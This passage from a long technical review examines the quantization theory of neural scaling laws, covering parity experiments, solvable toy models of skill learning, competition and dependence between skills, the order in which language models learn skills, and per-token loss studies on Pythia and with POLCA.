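| 100 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.84 |
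| 200 | 0.097 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.073 | 0.007 | 4.7 |

With 100 subtasks learned, a fifth of the list, the remaining loss is half what it would be with an infinite list. A straight line through the curve from 1 to 100 subtasks has a slope of about 0.50. Dividing by 1.134 to convert from subtasks to training steps gives 0.44, close to the measured 0.45. The match is partly luck, since a line from 10 to 100 subtasks would give 0.54. But a network that followed the theory perfectly would still produce a steeper curve than the prediction for an infinite list.

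The short list may also have affected the data results. When Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of alpha, the data exponent was substantially higher than alpha/(alpha+1) for small alpha. They think early stopping is responsible. The average test loss reached its minimum before the network had finished learning subtasks, so the recorded loss didn't reflect the subtasks learned later.

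A network that trains repeatedly on the same examples can memorise the answers for subtasks it hasn't solved, and then tends to be overconfident on new inputs. Guessing gives a loss of 1 bit, but assigning 99 percent probability to the wrong answer gives a loss of 6.6 bits. A few rare subtasks can therefore raise the average loss while the network is still improving on others. Michaud and colleagues used no regularisation, the general term for measures that discourage memorisation.

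The count of subtasks learned, which included those learned after the stopping point, matched the theory. This fits the paper's explanation, but it fits a short list of subtasks equally well, because a short list steepens the loss curve without changing how many subtasks the network learns. A short list also distorts the slope most when alpha is small and the rare subtasks make up more of the total. With 50 of the 500 subtasks learned, the slope is 1.1 times alpha for an alpha of 1, 1.7 times for 0.4, and 2.7 times for 0.2. Both causes may have contributed, and a rerun with regularisation and several thousand subtasks would help to separate them.

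The parameter exponents are harder to explain, because they were somewhat below alpha when alpha was small and somewhat above it when alpha was large. A short list can only make the slope steeper, and does so most at small alpha, where the measured slope was too shallow. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's size may affect both how well it trains and how much it can hold, which would fit the observation that larger networks often learn faster. The experiment therefore gives less support to the assumption that each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters than to the data threshold.

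### Progress before the loss drops

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can be learning a subtask during the plateau in its loss curve. They trained networks on single sparse parity problems and saw the same long plateau followed by an abrupt drop. During the plateau, the network made steady progress that was visible in its weights but not in its loss. Training was therefore not changing the weights more or less at random until it happened to find the right positions.

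When bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity is the product of the relevant bits. Early in training, the adjustment to a neuron's weight for some position depends on how the correct answer, multiplied by the bit at that position, correlates with whether the neuron is active. With three relevant bits, multiplying the answer by a relevant bit leaves a product of two bits, because that bit appears twice and cancels. Multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of four bits.

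A neuron's activity typically correlates more strongly with a product of two bits than with a product of four. The weights for the relevant positions therefore get a slightly more consistent signal from the start. This difference builds up over many steps, but the network's answers don't improve until the difference is large enough.

This is a problem for a theory that represents each quantum as a one or a zero. Halfway through the plateau, the network has part of the solution in its weights, so "not learned" describes its internal state poorly. Michaud replied in 2026 that "discreteness" lacks a formal definition. That is fair, but the missing definition is as much a problem for his own theory as for the objection, since discreteness distinguishes the theory from its rivals.

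The derivation of the power law requires only that the loss on each subtask have two levels and little in between. Hidden progress is compatible with this weak form of discreteness because it barely changes the loss. It does rule out a stronger form, in which the internal machinery for a skill appears all at once. The objection also mainly concerns training time. If a small network never solves a rare subtask, its loss on that subtask stays at 1 bit, however much partial progress its weights contain.

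The power law in training steps doesn't require even the weak form. Suppose the loss on each subtask fell gradually, as e^(−S × p_k) after suitable scaling of S, with no plateau. The average excess loss would have the same form as Hutter's expected error, with steps in place of examples, and on an infinite list it would still fall as S^(−alpha/(alpha+1)). The exponent comes from the frequencies of the subtasks, so even a close match between predicted and measured exponents would not have been evidence of discrete learning.

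Even for an individual subtask, crossing the cut-off of 0.1 bits is weak evidence of a discrete step, because a gradually falling loss would also cross it at a definite moment. The plateaus and drops in the curves are better evidence, but they depend heavily on the choice of parity, where knowing two of the three relevant positions does not help predict the answer. Majority problems, in which each position helps by itself, might have produced much more gradual curves.

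Michaud and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that real networks can learn separate skills roughly in order of frequency, and that the average loss can look smooth as a result. But the experimenters chose the skills, made their frequencies follow a power law, and used problems where partial solutions earn no credit. The results therefore can't show whether ordinary text has a similar structure.

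## Later toy models with solvable, competing and dependent skills

The original theory assumes that the time a network takes to learn a skill depends only on how often the data requires that skill. It doesn't derive this rule from how training changes the network's weights, and it treats all skills as independent. Later toy models provide that derivation and show where the rule fails.

### Built-in skills with adjustable strengths

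*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* simplifies multitask sparse parity so that the learning curves have an exact formula. An ordinary network must learn which bits matter for each subtask, but the solvable model already contains the right answer to every subtask, and training only has to increase the strength of each answer.

For each subtask k the model contains a function g_k. On inputs from subtask k it equals +1 or −1, depending on the parity, and on all other inputs it is 0. The model's output is

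a_1 × b_1 × g_1 + a_2 × b_2 × g_2 + …

where the a's and b's are adjustable numbers that start close to zero. The correct output has size S, so the model has fully learned subtask k when the product a_k × b_k reaches S. The paper calls this product the skill strength, R_k. No input belongs to two subtasks, so a change in one strength never affects the loss on another subtask.

One adjustable number per subtask could produce the same outputs. The product imitates a network with layers, in which a signal passes through one weight after another. The loss on subtask k is the squared error (S − R_k)² / 2. Gradient descent therefore changes a_k at the rate eta × p_k × b_k × (S − R_k), where eta is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The rate for b_k is the same with a_k in place of b_k. If the two numbers start out equal they stay equal, and their product obeys

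rate of change of R_k = 2 × eta × p_k × R_k × (S − R_k)

At first R_k is tiny, so it barely grows. Each of the two numbers speeds up the growth of the other, and R_k rises fastest when it is halfway to S. After that the remaining error, S − R_k, becomes small and growth slows down again. The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R_k / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) × e^(−2 × eta × p_k × S × T))

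Here T is the training time and R_k(0) is the strength at the start. If each subtask's strength were a single number instead of a product, it would grow at the rate eta × p_k × (S − R_k), which is highest at the start, so there would be no plateau. The product model is an exact version of Nanda's explanation of phase changes, in which two parts of a circuit are of little use without each other.

A lower starting strength makes the change look more abrupt because it lengthens the plateau without changing how long the rise takes. If the unit of time is 1/(2 × eta × p_k × S), a skill that starts at a thousandth of full strength reaches 5 percent after 4 units and 95 percent after 9.9. A skill that starts at a millionth takes 10.9 units to reach 5 percent, but the rise from there to 95 percent still takes 5.9.

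### Scaling laws from stretched copies of one curve

In the formula for R_k, the frequency p_k and the time T appear only as a product. Every subtask therefore has the same learning curve, stretched in time by a factor of 1/p_k. The original theory assumed this rule for training steps, but here it follows from gradient descent. The rule again gives the original exponent for training steps, alpha/(alpha+1), and the paper also recovers the original exponents for data and parameters.

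The original theory says that skills are learned one after another, which is only partly true even in this model. For alpha = 0.6 and a starting strength of a millionth, the formula predicts that each of the first three subtasks reaches 95 percent before the next one reaches 5 percent. The fifth starts to rise before the fourth has finished, and later subtasks overlap more. The power law still holds because it depends only on the curves having the same shape.

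The paper also derives a new result for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation, defined as C = N × T, where N is the number of skills the model has room for and T is the training time. The best division gives the model just enough time to learn the rarest skill it has room for, since any extra room or time would be wasted. This time is proportional to N^(alpha+1), so C is proportional to N^(alpha+2). Since the loss falls as N^(−alpha), it falls as C^(−alpha/(alpha+2)).

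For alpha = 0.4, ten times as much computation is best spent on 2.6 times as many parameters and 3.8 times as many training steps, which cuts the loss by 32 percent. For alpha = 0.1, the split is nearly even, at 3.0 and 3.3 times. This resembles the Chinchilla finding that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion, but any small alpha would give a nearly even split, so the match is only weak evidence for the theory.

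In the team's simulations with alpha = 0.1, the loss curve also departed visibly from the predicted power law, even with 50,000 skills. Correcting for the list's finite length removed most of the difference. This makes it more plausible that having only 500 subtasks distorted the exponents in the original experiment.

### Predicting a real network from one skill

A real network has no built-in parity functions, so the paper adds one constant for each resource to represent the difficulty of finding them. The team fitted each constant to a two-layer network trained on a single subtask. They then used that constant to predict when a similar network would learn each of five subtasks, with 32 task bits, 3 relevant positions and alpha = 0.6.

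For training time, the constant slows the model down by a factor of 22. With that one adjustment, the formula roughly predicted when each of the five rises began. The real network took longer to complete them because it needs several hidden neurons per subtask, and it has to wait for the slowest of these, which follow their own sigmoids at different speeds.

For data, the constant is the number of examples a subtask needs, and its fitted value was 800. An ideal learner would almost always find the right 3 positions out of 32 within 20 examples, because there are 4,960 possible choices. The network needed about 40 times as many examples. Below 800 examples, the adjusted model learns partially. With d examples, its skill strength is 1 − √(1 − d/800) of the full value, or 29 percent for 400 examples.

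The real network changed more abruptly than the solvable model, so it came closer to the original assumption of a sharp data threshold. The team guesses that a network treats a handful of examples from a rare subtask as noise in the more common subtasks.

For network size, the fitted constant was four hidden neurons per subtask, one more than the minimum in a hand-built network. The same value worked for all five subtasks, which supports the assumption that every quantum takes up the same amount of network capacity. But the results varied a lot between runs. Some networks used their neurons for a rare subtask and left a more common one unlearned, so networks tend to learn subtasks in order of frequency but don't always do so.

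The team also trained a transformer on five subtasks with alpha = 0.9. The time the kth skill took to reach 5 percent of full strength grew as k^(alpha+1), as predicted. Five subtasks are too few to show whether the agreement would hold for a much larger number of skills.

The solvable model gives stronger support for the original rule for training steps and explains the abrupt drops. It also makes a stronger independence assumption than the original model, because its skills share neither inputs nor weights. In an ordinary network, skills share most of their weights.

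### Competition for the same weights

*Physics of Skill Learning* examines what happens when skills share weights. It uses three toy models, each a simplification of the one before.

The Geometry model treats a network's parameters as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each skill is a direction in that space, and its level is how far the point has moved in that direction since training began, with 0 for an unlearned skill and 1 for a fully learned one. The total loss is the sum of p_k × (1 − level)² over all skills. Skills still contribute to the loss independently, but training now adjusts them all through the same parameters.

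The effect depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Suppose a common skill's gradient would change one weight by +0.9 and a rare skill's would change it by −0.1. Plain gradient descent changes the weight in proportion to the sum, +0.8, so the rare skill reduces the change in proportion to its gradient. Sign descent uses only the sign of the sum and moves every weight by the same fixed amount, so this weight moves up by the full step, as it would if the rare skill didn't exist.

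Once the common skill is almost complete, its gradient shrinks to, say, +0.02. The sum is then −0.08, and the weight moves a full step in the direction that helps the rare skill. The rare skill starts improving later, but then improves as fast as the common one did, because its low frequency no longer affects the size of the steps.

The team tested this with 1,000 parameters and two skills, the rarer of which made up between 5 and 50 percent of the data. Under plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rarer skill grew roughly as 1/p. Under sign descent it levelled off at about twice the time for the common skill, no matter how rare the other was. Adam gave results in between. (Sign descent is Adam with its averaging over past steps switched off.)

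Another experiment supports the idea that the delay comes from skills sharing the same parts of a network. The team trained networks to output the squares of two numbers, the second of which was zero in 99 percent of examples. Over 100 random seeds, ordinary networks learned the two squares one after the other, while networks with a separate part for each number did not and finished learning sooner.

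### From shared resources to falling dominoes

The Resource model drops the geometry and keeps only the competition. Let u_k be the part of skill k that is still missing, which falls from 1 to 0 during training. The model says

rate of change of u_k = −eta × p_k × u_k / (p_1 × u_1 + p_2 × u_2 + … + N_0)

where eta is the overall speed of learning. The numerator is the strength of the skill's own gradient, and the denominator adds up the gradients of all skills. Each skill therefore progresses in proportion to its share of the total. N_0 stands for effort that improves no skill, for instance because noise moves the weights back and forth. In the team's simulations it rose with noisier gradients, smaller batches and higher learning rates.

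Summing the equation over all skills shows why competition changes the scaling law. If N_0 is zero, the shares sum to 1 and the total missing skill falls at the constant rate eta, so the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of training steps S. In the original theory, the number grows only as S^(1/(alpha+1)), because each skill is learned only as its own weak gradient accumulates.

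The Domino model is the extreme case. It assumes no waste and frequencies that fall so steeply that one skill at a time accounts for almost the whole gradient. Every skill then takes the same time t_0, and each starts when the previous one ends. After S steps the network has learned n = S/t_0 skills. Substituting this into the usual excess loss of n^(−alpha) gives S^(−alpha), so the exponent for training steps, alpha_S, equals the exponent for parameters, alpha_N. Both equal alpha. (The paper uses the letter alpha for what is alpha + 1 here, so it writes this exponent as alpha − 1.)

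For alpha = 0.4, the Domino model predicts a step exponent of 0.4, compared with 0.29 in the original theory.

The Domino model needs steep frequencies, which conflict with the power law that the theory needs. In the Resource model, the missing fractions of two skills are related by u_j = u_i^(p_j/p_i), where p is a skill's frequency. Suppose the more common skill is 99 percent complete. If it is 100 times as common as the other, the rarer skill is still 95 percent missing, and if it is 10 times as common, the rarer skill is 63 percent missing. But for alpha = 0.4, the tenth skill is only 1.14 times as common as the eleventh, so the eleventh is already 98 percent complete. The two improve almost together rather than one after the other. The team saw the same in simulations, where clear sequences appeared only for the first few skills or for very steep frequencies.

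The two exponents are equal even without strict order, because the total rate of learning is constant as long as N_0 is negligible. N_0 matters more as training goes on, because the sum of the gradients shrinks while N_0 doesn't change. Once N_0 exceeds that sum, each skill is again learned at a rate proportional to its frequency, and the exponent returns to the original alpha/(alpha+1). The Resource model therefore predicts a loss curve that starts with the steeper slope and gradually shifts to the shallower one.

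The team repeated the original parity experiment and varied the settings that control how long past gradients influence Adam's updates. For the settings that trained the networks best, alpha_S tended to lie between the two predictions, alpha/(alpha+1) and alpha. No setting matched either formula exactly, and the parameter exponent also changed with the optimizer. In the original experiment, the time to learn a subtask grew approximately as k^1.13, between the Domino model's k^1 and the original rule's k^1.4.

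These results contradict the assumption that a skill's learning time depends only on its own frequency. That time also depends on what else the network is learning and on the optimizer, so the distribution of skills alone does not determine alpha_S.

Sharing also makes skills interfere with each other when they outnumber the parameters, because their directions then have to overlap. In simulations of the Geometry model with 10 parameters and up to 100 skills, progress on one skill could undo progress on another, and performance on some skills ended up worse than random guessing. This can't happen in the original theory, where a quantum stays learned once the model has learned it.

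In larger simulations with 1,000 skills, the paper highlights a parameter exponent of about 0.34 when skill frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly (alpha = 0). This happens to equal the Chinchilla value, while the original theory predicts zero. The finite number of skills could explain much of this exponent. A network that learned only the n most common of the 1,000 skills would show an exponent of about 0.37 between n = 10 and n = 250, even without any geometric effects.

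### Skills that need other skills

Competition can delay a skill, but it doesn't make one skill necessary for another. *Physics of Skill Learning* also contains a small test of dependence. A network with 50 hidden neurons had to report the parity of bits 1 and 2 of a 32-bit string, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four bits together. It began to improve on the third task just after it had mastered the first two.

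Four-bit parity is harder than two-bit parity, so the network might have learned it last anyway. As a control, the team replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated to the other two. The network learned this task much later than it had learned the original third task, so learning the two small parities had evidently helped it learn the combined one.

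Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, name the independence of subtasks as one of the main limitations of both multitask sparse parity and the original theory. In their version, compositional multitask sparse parity, no two subtasks share a relevant bit, and several control bits can be 1 at the same time. The answer is the parity of the relevant bits of all the selected subtasks. Inputs with one control bit on are called atomic, and inputs with several are called composite.

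The main experiment had four atomic subtasks, each with 4 relevant positions out of 64. The composite task combined all four, so its answer was the parity of 16 bits. Every batch contained 2,000 examples of each of the five tasks. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons.

Of 40 networks with different seeds, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. When Michaud and colleagues trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples.

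Frequency alone predicts the opposite, because removing the atomic examples raises the share of composite examples from 20 to 100 percent. If learning time were proportional to 1/p, the networks should have learned the composite task five times as fast. Competition between skills can't explain the result either, since a network trained on a single task has no competing skills.

The likely explanation is that large parities give a weak training signal. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. Early in training, a relevant bit of a 16-bit parity stands out only if a neuron's activity correlates with the product of the other 15 bits, and in an untrained network this correlation is practically zero. A network that already computes the four atomic parities only has to take the parity of those four values, which is no harder than one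 of the atomic subtasks.

If this explanation is right, depth should help, because a second hidden layer can combine the results of the first. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40, compared with 19). A further comparison suggested that the extra parameters were not the reason. But networks with one hidden layer did far better with atomic examples than networks with two did without them. Part of the benefit of atomic examples must therefore come from something other than combining earlier results in a later layer, which the paper does not identify.

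### What dependence does to the power law

The original power law holds only if a network with n quanta has learned the n most common ones. If every skill is rarer than the skills it depends on, learning skills in order of frequency also puts prerequisites first, so the power law still holds. If a common skill depends on a rarer one, the loss deviates from the power law.

To estimate the size of that deviation, suppose that alpha = 0.4 and the fifth most common skill depends on the hundredth. Once a network has learned all the other skills up to rank 100, the missing fifth skill adds about 27 percent to the excess loss. When the network learns it, the excess loss falls by about 21 percent in one step, compared with less than 1 percent for an ordinary step at that stage. A few such cases would put visible bumps in a loss curve. Many could change its slope, by an amount that depends on which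 skills require which others. Nobody has measured these dependencies in text.

*Physics of Skill Learning* adds dependencies between skills to the Resource model by multiplying a skill's rate of progress by a factor that stays near zero until the network has learned the prerequisites. In one simulation, the chain of dependencies ran from the rarest skill to the most common, and the network still learned the skills in that order. The team describes inferring the dependencies from observed learning curves as extremely challenging.

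Dependence also breaks the assumption that each skill has a fixed data threshold tau. The number of examples a network needs to learn the 16-bit parity differs by at least a factor of ten depending on what else is in the training data.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for separate skills inside trained networks. They trained networks on two unrelated groups of subtasks, each with its own composite task, and then removed as many neurons as they could without losing one of the composite skills, choosing those that mattered least for it. A little retraining often brought back part of the other composite skill too, though this varied a lot between seeds. The two skills had been sharing neurons, which is compatible with the original theory because it assumes only that skills use up capacity, not that each has its own part of the network. But because skills can share neurons, a count of parameters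 per skill is at best an average.

The researchers call the compositional task "fairly contrived" and point out that narrow training works well in many fields. Self-driving cars, for example, don't have to learn from a broad range of text. The experiment shows that dependence can override frequency, but it can't establish how often this happens in language.

### The order of learning in language models

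Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar structure in real language models in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order during training, that this order is similar across models, and that models learn simple skills before the combinations built from them.

They wrote 91 tasks with short, unambiguous answers. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a word, capitalizing it, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from four families with public training snapshots (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia). They tested about 20 snapshots per model from the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned at the first snapshot where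 the model's accuracy passed a fixed level, which was 80 percent in the main comparison.

The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and the smallest Pythia model had the lowest correlation. Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models with very different training data, had a correlation of 0.87. Models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, and learned multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning late.

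This agrees with the original theory's second hypothesis, that all networks learn skills in the same order. But the correlations dropped substantially when the team defined learning as reaching a set fraction of a model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy level. Liu and colleagues argue that the relative measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own low maximum without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but a fixed accuracy level is also biased, since it partly ranks tasks by difficulty. The team also put all tasks that a model never learned into one group at the end of that model's list, which may raise the agreement between models.

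The model usually learned a composite task no earlier than either of its components. This happened in 54 of 76 cases, whereas a random order without ties would put the composite last in only about 25. The model learned the composite before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3. Those 3 cases all involved the task of giving a word's first letter.

This result is weaker evidence of dependence than the parity experiment. A composite answer is right only if every step is right, so a model that does each of two steps correctly 85 percent of the time gets about 72 percent of the combinations. It therefore passes 80 percent later on the composite than on the parts, even if combining them requires no new skill. The 22 exceptions also show that the components the designers chose need not be the ones the model relies on. The team says its simple tasks may not be the smallest units of what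 a model computes.

The models' internal activity provides separate evidence against full independence. For each task, the team extracted a function vector, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal state as it is about to give a correct answer. They then predicted each composite task's learning curve using only the curves of other tasks with similar vectors. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation in accuracy over training, depending on the model. When the team predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error grew by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts don't capture.

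None of these measurements separates dependence from frequency. The study did not count how often the training text uses each skill, and copying a word is surely both simpler and more common than multistep arithmetic. Models trained on broadly similar text would learn skills in a similar order even if frequency were the only cause. The parity experiment avoided this problem by making all tasks equally common and then removing the simple ones from the training data. A comparable test for language would require training models on text without examples of one component skill.

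## Loss on single tokens in the Pythia language models

Another way to look for quanta in language is to follow the loss on single tokens as models get larger. Michaud and colleagues did this in 2023 using Pythia, a suite of transformers of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a text collection. They ran seven of these models, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on roughly 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set. They recorded each model's loss on every token, which gave each token its own scaling curve with seven points.

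For the first six models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5.6 percent. The exponent is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured. The largest model didn't fit the line, and Michaud and colleagues left it out of the fit, so the exponent is based on six points.

### Where the average loss comes from

Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had them on a larger share of tokens. These tokens contributed little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the actual next token a probability between 1/32 and 1/1024. For example, if 60 out of 100 tokens have losses of 0.05 bits each and 15 have losses of 7 bits each, the 60 add 3 bits to the total and the 15 add 105. A scaling law for the average loss therefore mostly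 describes tokens that the models predict badly.

Michaud and colleagues also evaluated the four smallest models at 143 training snapshots each. The share of tokens with near-zero loss grew over training, as it did with model size.

In multitask sparse parity, the losses form two separate groups, near 1 bit for unsolved subtasks and near 0 for solved ones. The Pythia losses did not split this way, which rules out the simplest version of the theory for language, in which learning any quantum lowers the loss on its predictions from the same value b to the same value a. But a and b surely vary between tokens. Loss can fall to nearly zero on the last word of a well-known phrase, while the word after "she ordered a" stays uncertain however good the model is. Many two-level curves with different levels could produce one broad distribution, so the curves of individual tokens are a better test.

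### One drop or several

The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the first kind of token as monogenic, meaning that the loss depends on a single quantum, and the second as polygenic, meaning that it depends on several. They describe a spectrum between the two and suggest that most tokens are polygenic.

The loss on a single token can easily fall gradually when several quanta affect it. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", one quantum might raise the probability of names, another might raise the probability of cities, and a third might supply the fact. If each makes "Paris" 16 times as probable, each lowers the loss by 4 bits, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. If a series of models gained the three quanta at different sizes, the loss would fall in three equal steps,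 which would look like steady progress on a plot with seven points.

The reductions in loss need not be equal or independent of each other. Minniti and colleagues give an example in which the loss levels can be calculated exactly. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining two parities with the NAND rule, which gives 0 if both parities are 1 and 1 otherwise. A network that knows neither parity can only assign a probability of three quarters to the answer 1, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. If it knows one parity, the answer is certain half the time and a coin flip the other half, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. The first parity learned therefore reduces the loss by 0.31 bits and the second by 0.5, regardless of which is learned first.

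On one of these tasks, the loss fell to about 0.5 bits early in training and stayed there for roughly 10,000 steps, until the network learned the second parity. This is a polygenic curve with visible steps. However, it shows change over time in a single training run, whereas the Pythia curves compare finished models.

The Pythia curves are also too coarse to show whether a single drop comes from a single quantum. Neighbouring models differ in size by an average factor of about 2.6. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, each model has about 2.6 times as many quanta as the next smaller one. A token whose loss falls in one drop may therefore depend on several quanta that the larger of two neighbouring models has learned and the smaller has not. The loss might even fall gradually with model size and still appear as one drop, if the whole decline happens within a factor of 2.6.

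### Can a gradual curve count against the theory?

If the loss never rises along a curve with seven points, six quanta can reproduce the curve exactly, one for each drop between neighbouring points, but so can a smooth function. The theory sets no limit on how many quanta a token may depend on, so calling every gradual curve polygenic would protect the theory from refutation. Michaud has raised this worry, and he and his coauthors had already acknowledged in the 2023 paper that a smooth underlying process might be a more parsimonious explanation than a large number of highly polygenic tokens.

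The worry is justified for any single curve, but the theory also has implications for many curves together. A quantum is useful for many predictions, so all the tokens that need it should improve at the same model size. Even a polygenic token should share each of its steps with other tokens. It would be evidence against the theory if explaining 10 million curves took nearly as many quanta as there are tokens. The 2023 study looked for shared mechanisms by clustering gradients, but only within one model at a time.

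Tokens whose loss rises with model size may also be a problem for the theory, since in the original derivation an extra quantum never makes a prediction worse. But a rising loss on one token doesn't always mean that the model has lost a skill. Suppose a word has a true probability of 1/100 in some context. A small model that gives it 1/20 has a loss of 4.3 bits when the word occurs, while a larger model with the correct probability has a loss of 6.6 bits. The larger model still does better on average over all the words that could come next. For single tokens, the theory therefore has to be loosened so that a quantum lowers the average loss on the predictions that use it but may raise the loss on some of them.

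### Noise and random seeds

Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, objects that even the sharp drops may be noise. The 2023 study used one training run per model size, so some of the difference in loss between neighbouring sizes comes from chance.

The average loss can fall smoothly even if this noise is large on single tokens. If a new seed typically changed the loss on each token by 1 bit, independently of other tokens, the average over 10 million tokens would change by only about 0.0003 bits. The clearest monogenic examples are also extreme cases selected from a very large set. If noise alone produced a clean drop on one token in 100,000, 100 of the 10 million tokens would show one. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and suggested training several seeds at each size to see whether the mean loss across seeds falls smoothly.

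Michaud later made a partial check with several seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model (a count that includes the parameters that encode the vocabulary). Many of the apparent drops became partial progress under other seeds, while some stayed sharp. Noise had therefore made many tokens look monogenic when they weren't, but it may not explain all the drops. The check covers only one model size, so it can test only drops that seem to happen just before or after that size. *PolyPythias* (2025) makes a broader check possible by adding 45 training runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

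Averaging over seeds, as the 2023 paper suggested, would not be enough. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin, Saphra and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Below a minimum size, no network succeeded. At many sizes above it, the networks formed two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that did poorly. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size, so the mean score improved fairly smoothly even though individual networks tended to either have the skill or lack it. The two groups remained when the team replaced the share of exactly correct answers with a continuous measure based on loss.

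They found a similar split in the loss of a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Only some of the retrained models relearned how to answer in the required format.

A smooth mean loss is therefore compatible with all-or-nothing learning. Suppose the loss on a token is 8 bits without a certain skill and 1 bit with it, and 30 percent of networks of a given size have the skill. The mean loss is 5.9 bits, but no individual network has a loss near that value. To detect a discrete skill, researchers have to look at the spread of losses across seeds. This makes the partial progress Michaud observed awkward for the theory. If a token were truly monogenic, its loss in networks trained from other seeds should be near one of the two levels, not between them. The tokens with partial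 progress could still be polygenic, but that explanation again makes the theory hard to refute.

Like the parity experiments, Zhao and colleagues' experiments are evidence against a strict order of learning, because networks of the same size trained on the same data can differ in whether they have a skill.

### Sudden changes during training

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed the loss on a million tokens through five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs. That makes them harder to dismiss as noise, because independent noise would not repeatedly produce the same changes.

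This result concerns change during a training run, not change across model sizes. A skill that is learned abruptly during training doesn't have to appear abruptly as models get larger. Induction heads, for example, form abruptly during training, but large models of many different sizes all have them by the end. Conversely, a skill that only models above a certain size can learn might still develop slowly in each of them.

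Chang and colleagues' other findings are mixed for the theory. Models learned more frequent tokens earlier, which fits the idea that frequency determines the order of learning. But models also forgot some predictions, and they describe later training as a gradual refinement of predictions for rarer word sequences. In the original theory, a network never loses a quantum or has only part of one.

### Splitting the loss by direction

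If a token depends on several quanta, its total loss may hide the separate steps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for separating these steps. POLCA tracks each token's loss during training and divides every change in that loss among different directions in the network's parameter space.

Between two nearby snapshots, training moves the parameters a short distance. The resulting change in a token's loss can be split among a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction contributes roughly the distance moved along it times the slope of the loss in that direction. If the parameters move 0.1 units in one direction, where the slope is −3, and 0.2 units in another, where the slope is −0.5, the loss changes by about −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4. POLCA adds a correction for the curvature of the loss. Summing the contributions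 of one direction over all snapshots gives a curve that the paper calls the projected loss.

The directions can be chosen in endless ways. At regular intervals during training, the team picked the direction in which the average loss curved most sharply, excluding the directions they already had. They later dropped any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run. For each remaining direction, they discarded the tokens whose projected loss rose and used a clustering program to group the others by the shape of their curves. Because the program clusters tokens separately for each direction, a token can belong to several groups, one for each skill needed to predict it.

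The team first tested the method on a transformer with about 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew in advance that the task involved two kinds of skill, handling each digit position and carrying a 1 from the previous position. Clustering the ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions but not the carries. The purest carry cluster contained 51.4 percent carries, which is hardly better than chance, since with random digits a carry reaches the tens place 45 percent of the time and the hundreds place 49.5 percent of the time.

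POLCA produced a cluster that was 97.3 percent carries. The table compares POLCA with other ways of splitting the loss. A breakthrough is late if it comes after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off.

| How the loss is split | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Not split | 51.4% | 0% |
| By individual parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| By random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
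| By directions of high curvature (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The carry result is good evidence that tokens with similar total losses can depend on different skills, and that this difference is detectable in the parameters. Even random directions revealed most of it. The evidence for late breakthroughs is less convincing. The paper dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, but even gradual curves have such a point. The 35.5 percent figure therefore measures how many clusters change late, not how many change abruptly. It also depends heavily on the choice of directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice an open question.

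For natural language, they trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Of 30 directions, 26 passed the filter, and 22 of these had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two clusters moved in opposite ways. One held noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "her brother, a doctor", and the other held similar phrases without that role, such as items in a list. Some projected losses changed suddenly while the total loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. Clusters based on total loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

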